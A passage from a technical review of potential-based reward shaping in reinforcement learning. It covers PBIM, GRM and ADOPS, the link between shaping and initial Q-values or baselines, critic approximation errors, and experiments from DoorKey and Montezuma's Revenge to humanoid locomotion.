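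The proof's one assumption is that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes later. Visit counts and RND satisfy this assumption, but empowerment does not, because it rewards the agent for reaching states where its future actions have a large influence.

The debt also depends on the agent's history, so a critic given only the current state has to average over different debts. This causes the same kind of error as a potential that counts subgoals the learner cannot observe. If the learner bootstraps at a time limit, a well-trained critic's estimate for the last state already includes the debt, so subtracting the debt there as well would count it twice.

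Forbes and colleagues see subtracting the bonuses late as an advantage. If the agent learned immediately that its bonuses would be cancelled, they would no longer guide its exploration. With the delay, they can guide it until learning propagates the subtraction back to earlier states.

Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, so cancelling them on the last step brings a large loss, and the agent may learn to avoid the states where episodes end, such as the goal. A second version of PBIM subtracts the running mean of the bonuses from each one, so that both the bonuses on ordinary steps and the final adjustment are about zero on average. Unlike an ordinary constant shift, this subtraction does not favour short or long episodes, because the final adjustment cancels it too.

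### Repaying sooner

In a longer paper from the same year, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, allowed the program to take bonuses back earlier. Their generalised reward matching (GRM) uses a function m that gives, for each bonus, the share to take back at each later step:

F′_t = F_t − [m(t, 0) F_0/γ^t + m(t, 1) F_1/γ^(t−1) + … + m(t, t) F_t].

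The shares of each bonus that the program subtracts must add up to 1, and it may not subtract a bonus before adding it. Under these two conditions and the earlier assumption about later actions, the optimal policy stays the same. If the program subtracts everything on the last step, GRM becomes PBIM. If it subtracts each bonus immediately, the shaping cancels out. Forbes and colleagues also prove that every potential-based reward that meets their condition on actions has an equivalent in GRM form.

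In the experiments, each bonus is taken back after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 1, the agent receives F_t − F_{t−1}/γ, which is ordinary shaping with a potential equal to the bonus the agent has just received, divided by γ. It therefore also has a per-step term. With γ = 0.995, an agent that keeps receiving a bonus of 1 gets 1 − 1/0.995, or about −0.005, at each step, which slightly penalizes it for staying where it earns the bonus.

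A different approach puts the history into the state. In work cited by Bahrpeyma, Lidayan and colleagues study Bayes-adaptive MDPs, in which the state includes the agent's current beliefs about the task. They identify conditions under which a class of potential-based bonuses preserves the best way to explore and exploit given those beliefs, and conditions that limit the harm from other bonuses.

### Keys, doors and cliffs

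The main test of PBIM and GRM was DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The only task reward is 1, for reaching the goal. The agents used PPO with a memory, and the bonus was α divided by the number of visits to the agent's current position during the episode, counted separately with and without the key. The table gives the number of training steps before the agents solved the task reliably, and the average episode length after that. The weak setting has α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, and the strong one has α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995.

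| Treatment of the bonus | Weak: training steps | Weak: episode length | Strong: training steps | Strong: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | never solved | 634.8 |
| Bonus alone | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | never solved | 634.7 |
| PBIM, mean subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
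| GRM, D = 10, mean subtracted | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

In the strong setting, agents that kept their bonuses took 62 steps to finish a task that other agents finished in about 37, which fits the dawdling calculation. Agents using PBIM with the mean subtracted learned almost five times as fast but still took 51 steps. Under the guarantee, a 51-step route cannot be optimal, yet the agents were still taking it when training ended. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a repayment at the end can mislead the agent so much that it takes too long to find the best policy.

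A delay of ten steps gave the most consistent results. With D = 1, the agents in the strong setting also found short routes (35.7 steps without subtracting the mean and 37.5 with it), but they needed 5.86 million and 1.67 million training steps, respectively. All of these comparisons call for some caution because the published spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across repeated training runs.

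The second test was cliff walking, in which an agent moves along the edge of a cliff to a goal, losing 1 point per step and 100 if it falls. An agent needs no bonus on such a small grid, so the test showed only whether the conversion keeps the bonus from doing harm. In the first paper, Q-learning agents with an RND bonus did not reach the goal, while those using PBIM with the mean subtracted did as well as agents without a bonus. In the second, agents without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, and agents with plain RND needed about 4,000 to reach similar returns.

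The first paper reported that an agent with PBIM earned significantly more than one with no bonus on a cliff 50 cells long, although neither learned a stable route. The advantage did not reappear in the second paper, where agents without a bonus earned about 48 of a possible 49 in the final test, as much as any of the others.

### The size of the repayment

The deduction on the last step that cancels the earlier bonuses grows exponentially with the length of the episode. An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, beyond which rewards count for little. The table shows the deduction for an agent that receives a bonus of 1 on every step before the last.

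| Steps with a bonus | Repayment, γ = 0.999 (horizon 1,000) | Repayment, γ = 0.99 (horizon 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 65 |
| 100 | 105 | 173 |
| 640 | 897 | 62,000 |
| 4,500 | 89,000 | 4 × 10^21 |

The deduction that cancels the bonuses at the end of an episode would not affect an agent that knew the exact values, because discounting offsets its growth and it is the same for every action. A learning agent with a short horizon has trouble at both ends of the episode. Early on, the deduction is thousands of steps away, and until the critic has learned to predict it, the agent values its bonuses in full. Near the end, the critic has to predict an enormous loss, and small relative errors in that prediction outweigh the task reward. After 640 steps with γ = 0.99, an error of 1 per cent in the predicted deduction is 620, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1. When the deduction reaches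 10^21, even ordinary rounding in the computer's arithmetic erases the task reward.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must get through long stretches of dangerous rooms before it scores. Episodes lasted up to 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonuses was 0.99. A single bonus from the start of the longest episodes therefore grows by a factor of more than 10^19 before PBIM subtracts it, and the experiments produced rewards of about that size. PPO agents with RND bonuses and PBIM almost immediately learned to stand still with probability close to 1, and never scored a point. Subtracting the mean did not help.

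Shorter delays avoid the explosion, since with D = 1 the interest is only about 1 per cent. In trial runs, shorter delays did consistently better, and D = 1 did best. But over ten runs per version, GRM with D = 1 still scored significantly lower than RND alone, with a p-value of 0.009 when the program subtracted the mean and 0.031 when it didn't. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.) With such a short delay, the agent can soon learn that the bonuses are worthless, and it rarely scores in this game without them.

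Fading the bonus out failed in another way. The group used the PIES schedule to reduce the RND bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Their final scores were lower than with RND alone, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

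Forbes and colleagues attribute these failures to the guarantee itself. PBIM and GRM make the total of the remaining shaping rewards independent of the agent's actions, which is more than policy invariance requires. For example, setting the bonus equal to the task's own reward doubles every return and does not change the best policy, but GRM would still cancel the bonus and lose the information in it.

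Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), leaves a bonus alone unless it would reverse a judgement about the task. It needs two critics, one for task rewards and one for bonuses. Let V_E and V_I be the values of the current policy in task rewards and in bonuses, and let Q_E be the task value of the action under consideration. With the bonus, the action is worth Q_E + F + γV_I(s′) in total, and ADOPS compares this with V_E + V_I:

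- If the action is worse than the policy's average for the task (Q_E < V_E), ADOPS lowers the bonus until the total is just below V_E + V_I, unless it already is.
- If the action is at least as good as the average for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus until the total reaches V_E + V_I, unless it already does.

Suppose V_E is 5 and V_I is 2, so that the threshold is 7.

| Task value of the action | Value of its bonuses | Total before | Correction | Total after |
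|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | slightly more than −1 | just below 7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | none | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | none | 9 |

ADOPS does not need to take bonuses back later, and it works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions. In the third row, however, the action that is better for the task only matches the current policy, so the corrected rewards alone do not push the agent towards it. The proof for ADOPS therefore assumes that training never settles on a policy when a slightly different one would be preferable under any mixture of the two. It also treats the values as exact, but the program has only the critics' estimates. If the task critic misjudges an action, ADOPS corrects the bonus in the wrong direction.

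Because critics are least reliable early in training, the group also tested ADOPES, which introduces the correction gradually. Agents start with the plain RND bonus, which remains throughout training while the weight of the correction rises from 0 to 1. ADOPES did best on Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs per method. It scored significantly more than RND alone (p = 0.038) and far more than PIES (p = 0.0000024). Plain ADOPS also clearly beat PIES. Its average score was higher than RND's, but the group reports no significant difference between the two.

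The advantage over RND is modest evidence, since the group compared three versions of its method with the same baseline in a single game. Some of the early progress may also come from the size of the bonus rather than the correction. A version of ADOPES that started with half the usual bonus learned faster than the others. Forbes and colleagues also attribute the good start of PIES to bonus size, because its bonus passed through smaller and apparently better values as it faded to zero.

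## 2003 to 2025: learners that stop short of the optimum

The agents that played Montezuma's Revenge ran out of training steps long before they found the best way to play, as most agents do. For such agents, it matters less whether shaping preserves the optimum than whether it makes the task easier to learn. Bahrpeyma notes that this second question has been answered in theory only for particular methods. The answer depends a lot on how the agent estimates values and where those estimates start.

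### Starting values in a table

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents that keep their values in a table. One starts from Q_0(s, a) and receives shaping rewards, while the other starts from Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amount at every update.

We can see why in the three-state chain, where the potentials are −6 in A, −3 in B and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.9 and Q_0 = 0. When the agent steps from A to B, the shaped learner's error is 3.3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 3.3. The other learner gets no reward, and its error is 0 + 0.9 × (−3) − (−6) = 3.3.

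The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values, so with those rules both agents behave identically. One example is the ε-greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest Q-value except for a small share ε of random moves. Wiewiora concluded that with a finite set of states, a programmer could set the initial Q-values instead of adding shaping rewards.

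He also warned, based on this result, that if Q-values start below their true level, the number of steps an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they start above it and actions have predictable effects, the number grows only polynomially. A potential can move an agent from the second case to the first without changing the optimal policy.

The equivalence does not carry over to neural networks. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for it "unrealistically strict". In a table, each entry can change independently, so it makes no difference whether Φ is a starting value or a permanent addition. In a network, every update also changes the values of other states, so even if the network is first trained to output Φ, later updates can overwrite Φ everywhere. Shaping instead acts like a fixed Φ(s) added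 to the network's output, and the network has to learn what remains after subtracting Φ. Wiewiora left this case to future research, suggesting that shaping might help an agent with a restricted representation of the state.

### Complete returns: the potential as a baseline

Some policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, use no value estimates. They run an episode to its end, then adjust the policy for each action taken, in proportion to the return that followed it. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, shaping subtracts Φ(s_t) from the return from step t, because the other shaping terms cancel.

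A standard technique is to subtract a number that depends only on the state, called a baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The update multiplies the baseline by the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability. Averaged over the actions, this product equals the baseline times the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities, which is 0 because the sum is always 1.

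In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to shaping and proved that a potential does not change the expected policy gradient but can raise or lower the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose an episode has one step, with a reward of 10 for going left and 8 for going right. The policy chooses each direction half the time, and increasing its single parameter makes left more likely. The update is then half the return after going left and minus half the return after going right.

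| Potential of the state | Update after left | Update after right | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 9.5 | −8.5 | 0.5 | 81 |
| 0 (no shaping) | 5 | −4 | 0.5 | 20.25 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 18 | −4 | 5 | 0.5 | 20.25 |
| 30 | −10 | 11 | 0.5 | 110.25 |

The average update is always 0.5 towards left. A potential of 9, the average reward, removes the noise completely. Potentials above 18 or below 0 increase it. With a potential of 30, the agent needs about 5.4 times as many episodes to estimate the direction as well as it would without shaping.

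*Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) had already observed that the potential becomes the baseline in policy-gradient methods. It derives an upper bound on the variance that is no larger than the bound for the usual baseline, V^π. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller variance, and the paper acknowledges that the benefit of a particular baseline is generally hard to assess.

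If an agent learns from complete returns, a potential cannot guide it before its first success, although designers usually add one for that purpose. If every episode so far has ended without a reward, every return from a given state is −Φ(s), whatever the agent did there. Shaping makes single updates nonzero, but they push the policy in random directions.

### Gupta and colleagues' experiments

Gupta and colleagues also report that potential-based shaping often does serious damage in practice, but some of their clearest evidence comes from potentials that the theorem doesn't cover. In Cart Pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can score at most 500. The designer's advice was a bonus for each action that agreed with a known policy, either good or bad. The group compared adding the bonus directly, using it as a potential, and using their own method, BARFI.

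| Use of the advice | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Added directly to the reward | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 |

The shaped agent did the opposite of what the advice recommended. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor, which makes γ times the next bonus minus the current one slightly negative when the agent keeps following the advice. For agents that learn from complete returns, there is a simpler explanation. The shaping terms telescope, and because this potential depends on the action, they change the return from step t by −Φ(s_t, a_t). An action that the advice recommends therefore loses exactly its bonus. The agent would have to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions, but the experiment omitted this correction.

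In Mountain Car, the same use of advice scored 0 out of a possible 1, whether the bonus was for a good policy's actions or for high speed. Adding the speed bonus directly scored 0.63. The difference fits the baseline argument, because a bonus added directly can draw an agent towards higher speeds before it has ever reached the top, but a potential cannot do this when the agent learns from complete returns.

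### Critics that are exact and critics that are not

In an actor-critic method, an exact critic cancels the potential, so shaping can help or hurt the actor only through the critic's errors.

Some of these errors disappear with training. Others remain because the critic cannot represent V − Φ, even if it could represent V. For example, suppose two states, x and y, have true values of 1 and 0.8, with no discounting. The critic estimates the value of a state s as wf(s), where w is its only adjustable weight and f is a feature with f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0.8. With w = 1, it matches both values exactly.

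Now add a potential of 0 in x and 0.5 in y. The critic has to fit 1 in x and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in y, and no single weight does both. The least-squares fit is

w = (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3)/(1² + 0.8²) = 1.24/1.64 ≈ 0.756,

which gives estimates of 0.76 for x and 0.60 for y. An agent choosing which state to enter also counts the shaping reward, which is higher by 0.5 for y. It therefore compares 0.76 with 0.60 + 0.5 = 1.10 and chooses y, although x is better. The potential obeys every rule about discounts, terminal states and rewards, but the agent loses 0.2.

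More experience does not correct the choice. If the agent visits only y, the critic fits that state exactly with w = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and x scores 0.375 against 0.80 for y. If it visits only x, w is 1, and x scores 1 against 1.30 for y. Any mix of visits gives a weight between these two, and y always looks better.

A general formula shows where the error comes from. For a critic that weights fixed features, write P(V) for its best fit to a function V. After adding the potential back, the agent's estimate is

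P(V − Φ) + Φ = P(V) + [Φ − P(Φ)].

The bracketed term is the part of the potential that the critic cannot represent. In the example, it is −0.24 in x and +0.30 in y. A potential proportional to the feature, such as 0.5 in x and 0.4 in y, would have done no harm, because the critic could have fitted V − Φ, with w = 0.5 in this case.

The bracket can also cancel an error that the critic would have made without shaping. If the true values were 1 and 0.3, the same critic would overestimate y by about 0.30. A potential of −0.5 in y would change the targets to 1 and 0.8, which the critic can fit exactly. Setting Φ = V works for any critic of this kind, because the critic then only has to output 0. Whether shaping helps or hurts therefore depends on whether V − Φ is easier or harder for the network to represent than V.

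A programmer can remove this effect by building the potential into the critic, so that its output is the network's value minus Φ(s). The potential then cancels at every training step, so the network learns V as it would without shaping. But this also removes any benefit of shaping.

A large modern network, with far more than one weight, could fit both functions in the example. But the same difficulty can arise before training finishes if V changes smoothly across the map and Φ has sharp edges, such as a jump at every doorway. Only experiments can show how often this misleads real agents.

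### The ideal potential on a 25 by 25 grid

The most natural candidate for a helpful potential is V∗. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) state as a theorem in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that V∗ is optimal "for credit assignment and learning efficiency". In their proof, as in the three-state chain, only the best actions keep an expected reward of 0, so the agent can recognise a mistake at once. They used the idea to learn a potential from many similar tasks and apply it to new ones.

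The proof establishes which policies are optimal under the shaped rewards, but the speed of learning also depends on the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning agents the exact V∗ as a potential in a 25-by-25 grid, where the only reward was for reaching the opposite corner. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 converged quickly, but their performance took much longer to settle.

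The first update of each Q-value explains the difference. While the table still holds a single starting value Q_init, an update raises an action's value if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q_init,

and lowers it if the shaped reward is smaller. In their other grid experiments γ was 0.95 and the learning rate 0.1. If the same settings applied here, a start at −1 puts the threshold at −0.05. A step away from the goal has a shaped reward of −0.0975 × 0.95^(d−1), where d is the distance to the goal. From 15 steps outwards this is above −0.05, so the update makes a wrong move look better than the moves the agent has not tried. The agent then repeats the first move it happened to try, right or wrong, and it starts 48 steps from the goal.

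When values start at 1, the threshold is 0.05, and even the best actions fall short of it, so the agent keeps choosing the action it has tried least. With four actions per cell, the table has 2,500 entries, so 100,000 steps allow about 40 updates for each. Each update lowers a good action's value by only about half a per cent. After 40 updates that value is still near 0.8, so the agent uses all its steps lowering values that started too high.

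Müller and Kudenko argue that the best starting value lies just below 0. The value of the first correct action the agent tries then rises above the others, and the values of wrong actions fall. They report that starting at 0.01 solved the slow settling, but they describe this value as pessimistic about the best actions, so they may have meant −0.01.

### Matching potentials to rewards and starting values

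From the same first update, they derived what a potential has to satisfy to guide a new agent well. Let r be the task's reward on ordinary steps, and let s′ be a state with a higher potential than s. A step from s to s′ should look better than an untried action, a step back should look worse, and staying in place should not look better:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init

r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q_init

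r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q_init.

Steps that end the episode have their own conditions, because the terminal state has a potential of 0. The shaped reward for reaching the goal, r_g − Φ(s), should be above a threshold, and the shaped reward for any other ending, r − Φ(s), should be below it, where r_g and r are the rewards before shaping. Müller and Kudenko again use (1 − γ)Q_init as the threshold. For a learner that values terminal states at 0, the threshold would be Q_init itself, because there is no later value to add to the reward.

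Either way, the potentials of states next to an ending can differ by at most r_g − r. In a task that gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they can differ by at most 1. In a task that gives −1 on every step, including the last, they must all be equal, so no potential can make the goal look good and other endings look bad. The incentive to finish at the goal rather than elsewhere has to come from the task's own reward.

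When each step raises the potential only slightly, the per-step term can also outweigh the increase. Müller and Kudenko address this with a potential that grows exponentially, using a base of 32 in their experiments. Suppose the original potential rises from 0 at the start of the grid to 1 at the goal, or about 0.021 per step. With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for a step forward turns negative once the potential exceeds about 0.4. With the exponential potential, the reward is positive anywhere in the grid if the step raises the original potential by more than 0.015. Dividing the exponential potential by a positive constant preserves these signs, so a designer can still scale it to fit the band.

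The starting values and the ordinary reward remain in the inequalities, and a constant removes them. Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward of every ordinary step. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, every shaped tabular learner then behaves like an unshaped one whose values start at r/(1 − γ) + Φ(s), whatever Q_init is. The first term is the value of never reaching the goal, and the second makes the agent initially prefer states with higher potential.

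### What the shift did in the grid

Müller and Kudenko tested the shift with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. They based the potential on the distance to the goal, which is perfect guidance in an empty grid. Episodes ended after 250 steps, and each setting had five training runs of 250,000 steps.

When only the goal gave a reward, the agents whose shift matched their starting value learned the optimal route very quickly, while the others showed no improvement by the end of training. The matching shifts for the three starting values are −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step. So with the same potential, map and optimal policy, a difference of a few hundredths per step can determine whether an agent learns anything in the training time it has.

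When every step gave −1, the matching shift again did best, but some runs learned almost at once and others never did. With Q_init = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the constant is −20. The shift cancels the −1 on ordinary steps, but ending an episode now gives a reward of about 19, because the potential jumps from about −20 to 0. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to 0 when time ran out, so an agent could receive this reward in whatever cell it was in. Some agents then kept returning to that cell. A longer time limit would make it more likely that an agent finds the real goal first.

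### Cart Pole and Mountain Car

A programmer can set a table's starting values directly, but a network's starting values depend on its random weights, and training changes them even for states the agent has not visited. Shifting the potential requires no access to the network. Müller and Kudenko tested such shifts with DQN, using γ = 0.99 and ten training runs per shift.

In Cart Pole, which gives 1 per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, the potential was higher the more upright the pole was. Agents with a shift of 0 or less learned faster and ended with better policies than agents without shaping. With any positive shift, episode lengths stayed close to zero, probably because of the reward at the end of the episode. A shift of 1 gives the states a potential of about −100, so dropping the pole earns about 100 at once, while balancing it earns about 2 per step. Balancing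 forever is still worth twice as much, as the theorem requires, but an untrained agent receives the 100 first.

In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. This is imperfect advice, since the car has to slow down each time it turns. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced agents that reliably solved the task, and a shift of 1, which cancels the −1 reward per step, gave the best policies. The runs also differed little, so the problem with time limits in the grid did not recur. The networks' starting values were mostly between −1 and 1, which changes the ideal shift by at most 0.01, so Müller and Kudenko did not adjust the shift to match them.

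### The agent's own estimate as a potential

A learner's own estimate of V∗ improves during training. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use this estimate as the potential, multiplied by a number η:

Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V is the current estimate.

Such a potential changes with every update and depends on what the learner has done, so the telescoping proof does not apply. Adamczyk and colleagues instead analyzed the updates and proved that, in the tabular case, the values converge to V∗/(1 + η) if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The gaps between actions are unchanged. With η = 2, two actions worth 9 and 8 would end at 3 and 2, so the agent would still choose the better one.

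For γ = 0.99, the upper limit of the proven range for η is 0.005. The experiments used values from 0.5 to 10, or 100 to 2,000 times that limit. In a small grid with γ = 0.8, the best η was about three times the proven limit and reduced the number of updates before convergence by roughly 20 per cent.

Part of the effect resembles a change in the learning rate. For a learner that estimates only V, substituting the potential into the temporal-difference error gives

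r + (1 + η)[γV(s′) − V(s)].

This is the same as dividing the reward by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learner takes steps three times as large towards values a third of the size. For a learner of Q-values, an additional term lowers the values of actions that already look worse than the best one. That term can make good choices stand out sooner, but it can also reinforce an early misjudgement.

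The largest test covered 40 Atari games, with DQN agents trained for 10 million steps. Shaping improved scores by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled them in 5, but it made the agents worse in 6. The median score across games, measured relative to human players, rose from 45 to 60 per cent. An η of about 2 worked best overall.

The counts for single games overstate the method's benefit, because Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six non-zero values of η for each game after seeing the results of five runs per value. Even six useless variants would often include one that beat the baseline by chance. This makes the 6 losses notable, since none of the six values helped in those games. They suggest choosing η = 0 for such games, but identifying them requires a search, and theirs took about 1,600 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

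The proof was a poor guide to what worked. Negative values of η did worse than the largest positive value tested, even though they were within the proven range, which extends down to −1. With DQN, shaping improved results only when the potential came from the fast-changing network, although one would expect a steadier potential from the slowly changing copy that DQN keeps to steady its updates. With TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, shaping looked promising on a pendulum task. On Hopper the gain was small enough to be chance, and on Humanoid, a simulated robot with many joints, there was no significant gain.

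### Losing time and losing the task

The usual defence of invariance is that a bad potential only delays learning, whereas other kinds of bonus can teach the agent a policy that fails the task. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, make this case for potentials from a language model, which scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to its current subgoal. They argue that wrong scores "can only slow learning, not corrupt the fixed point", unlike reward functions that a language model writes freely. In a three-state task, they confirmed that the best policy stayed the same under four potentials, including a deliberately misleading one much larger than the task's reward.

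Hounwanou and colleagues concede that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Their training experiment did not test this, because they switched the shaping off to save computing time. Their formula also needs a correction before the defence applies. It uses the old subgoal g for both potentials in a step, as γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), but when the subgoal changes to g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′). If the potential is 1 for the subgoal just completed and 0 for the next one, the agent keeps a bonus of about 1. Using g′ in the first term would restore the cancellation. The three-state test had no subgoals, so it could not reveal the problem.

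The guarantee of policy invariance is less useful when the training budget is fixed, even if the shaping formula is correct. Müller and Kudenko's agents had a perfect potential and no way to learn the wrong task, yet those with unsuitable starting values had not solved the grid when training ended. A user who receives such an agent is no better off than one whose agent learned to chase a bonus. In the baseline example, a potential of 30 multiplied the number of episodes needed by 5.4. If an unshaped agent needed half of the training budget, the shaped one would need about 2.7 times the full budget.

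Under the same limit, a bonus that changes the task can be the better choice, as Grześ argued in the case of leaving out the discount. On Cart Pole, good advice added directly brought agents to 498.9 points out of 500. But bad advice added the same way left them at 9, and more training would only have taught them to follow it more closely. BARFI is designed to avoid this outcome without relying on policy invariance. It repeatedly trains a policy on a weighted mixture of rewards, measures it on the original task, and adjusts the weights based on the result, so it can learn to ignore bad advice. This adds a layer of optimisation around the whole training process.

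The defence holds when more training would remove the agent's errors. A developer can then respond to slow progress by training longer, because the shaped task still ranks all policies correctly. The defence fails when the agent's critic cannot represent V − Φ. In the one-feature example, the agent keeps choosing y however long it trains, although it would have chosen x without the potential.

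## 2019 to 2026: measured changes in behaviour

Several experiments since 2019 recorded how agents behaved during training as well as their final scores. Agents stopped in front of walls, moved in circles or walked into lava under rewards that left the best policy unchanged. Few of these studies used the exact shaping formula, so most of their results are not direct evidence about it.

### Distance rewards and local optima

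*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal and the designer can measure the agent's distance from it. In the reward tested, an episode earns 1 if it ends within a set distance of the goal. Otherwise it earns the negative of the remaining distance. Any success therefore scores more than any failure, so the best policy for an agent that can reach the goal is still to go there.

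PPO agents trained on this reward never got that far. In a two-dimensional maze, they learned to move into a corridor at the top and stayed there in all five runs. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot could not get past the wall between it and the goal, because the route around the wall first leads away from the goal.

In a third task, the agent moved over a 13 by 13 grid of pixels without walls. The pixels were all initially off, and the agent had to switch on those that made up a given picture. An untrained agent switches on more wrong pixels than right ones, which increases the distance between the grid and the picture, so the agents soon learned never to switch any on. In a Minecraft building task, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

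Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite this as an earlier case of their own finding, but the reward differs from potential-based shaping. With Φ equal to minus the distance and no discounting, the reward for a failed episode is exactly the boundary term that Grześ's zero rule removes. The distance reward preserves the best policy but not the ranking of the others. Suppose one policy always stops behind a wall, 5 units from the goal. Another goes around the wall, succeeds 10 per cent of the time and otherwise ends 12 units away. The distance reward gives them −5 and −10.7, although only the second ever succeeds. Correct shaping would have kept the second ahead by 0.1.

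To fix this, Trott and colleagues propose Sibling Rivalry, which runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. A failed attempt's reward is its distance from where the other attempt ended minus its distance to the goal, capped at 0. If both attempts end in the same corridor, leaving it therefore improves the reward. With this change, PPO reached the goal of the two-dimensional maze in all five runs. Two methods that learn from the plain success reward, one based on curiosity and one that relabels failed attempts, each reached it in one run out of five.

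### A running humanoid

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids or simple control tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds by controlling its ten leg joints. They added three terms to the basic reward, for keeping the body upright, keeping it about 0.6 metres high, and keeping the legs symmetrical. One group of agents received these terms as a direct bonus R(s) at every step, and another received them as a potential, with Φ = R.

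Over ten runs of each method, the potential form learned only slightly faster and reached only a slightly higher basic reward. Its final returns also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct bonus and 2.03 without advice.

The two forms differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each piece of advice from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Agents with a heavily weighted direct bonus followed the advice but ran less well. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential form gave similar results across most of the range. At the tuned weights, it also left the robot more freedom, with an average body height of 0.639 metres against 0.596 for the direct bonus.

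However, these agents lacked the guarantee of policy invariance. Jeon and colleagues found that learning was unstable with the correct formula, so they left γ out of the shaping reward while PPO continued to discount with 0.99. As in the earlier cases of mismatched discounts, this amounts to correct shaping plus 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step. The upright advice, which had a weight of 5 as a direct bonus and 1 as a potential, therefore left behind a direct bonus with a weight of 0.01. Even at ten times the tuned weight, this leftover bonus had a weight of only 0.1, compared with 50 for the direct version, which helps explain why the weights mattered so little.

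The cause of the instability is less clear. The three potentials add up to at most 6, so the correct formula subtracts at most 0.06 per step from an agent that keeps its posture, while following the commanded speed earns up to 15.

### The same advice as a reward and as a potential

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, made a similar comparison with advice that was often wrong. The advice came from a small vision-language model, which compared pairs of pictures of a robot arm and picked the one where the arm was closer to completing the task. A network learned from these choices to score each picture. One group of agents received the score as part of the reward, and another received it as a potential.

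Agents given the potential did better than agents given only the success reward in all five tasks, with five runs per method. Agents given the direct reward also did better in the window-opening and microwave tasks, but in the button, stove burner and light switch tasks, the direct reward interfered with learning and could leave agents with a worse policy.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program whose error rate they could set, and trained 20 agents at each setting to open a door. When most judgements were wrong, the agents at first did worse than those without shaping. They still learned the task, even when every judgement was wrong, and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that misdirected exploration was more efficient than none. The results support the usual defence of potentials, at least when the agent has enough training time to recover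 from wrong judgements.

### 160 runs on two small grids

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potentials with the exact formula. Their grid is 9 by 9 cells, including the border, and a line with a single opening separates the start from the goal. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The program draws a new map for each episode.

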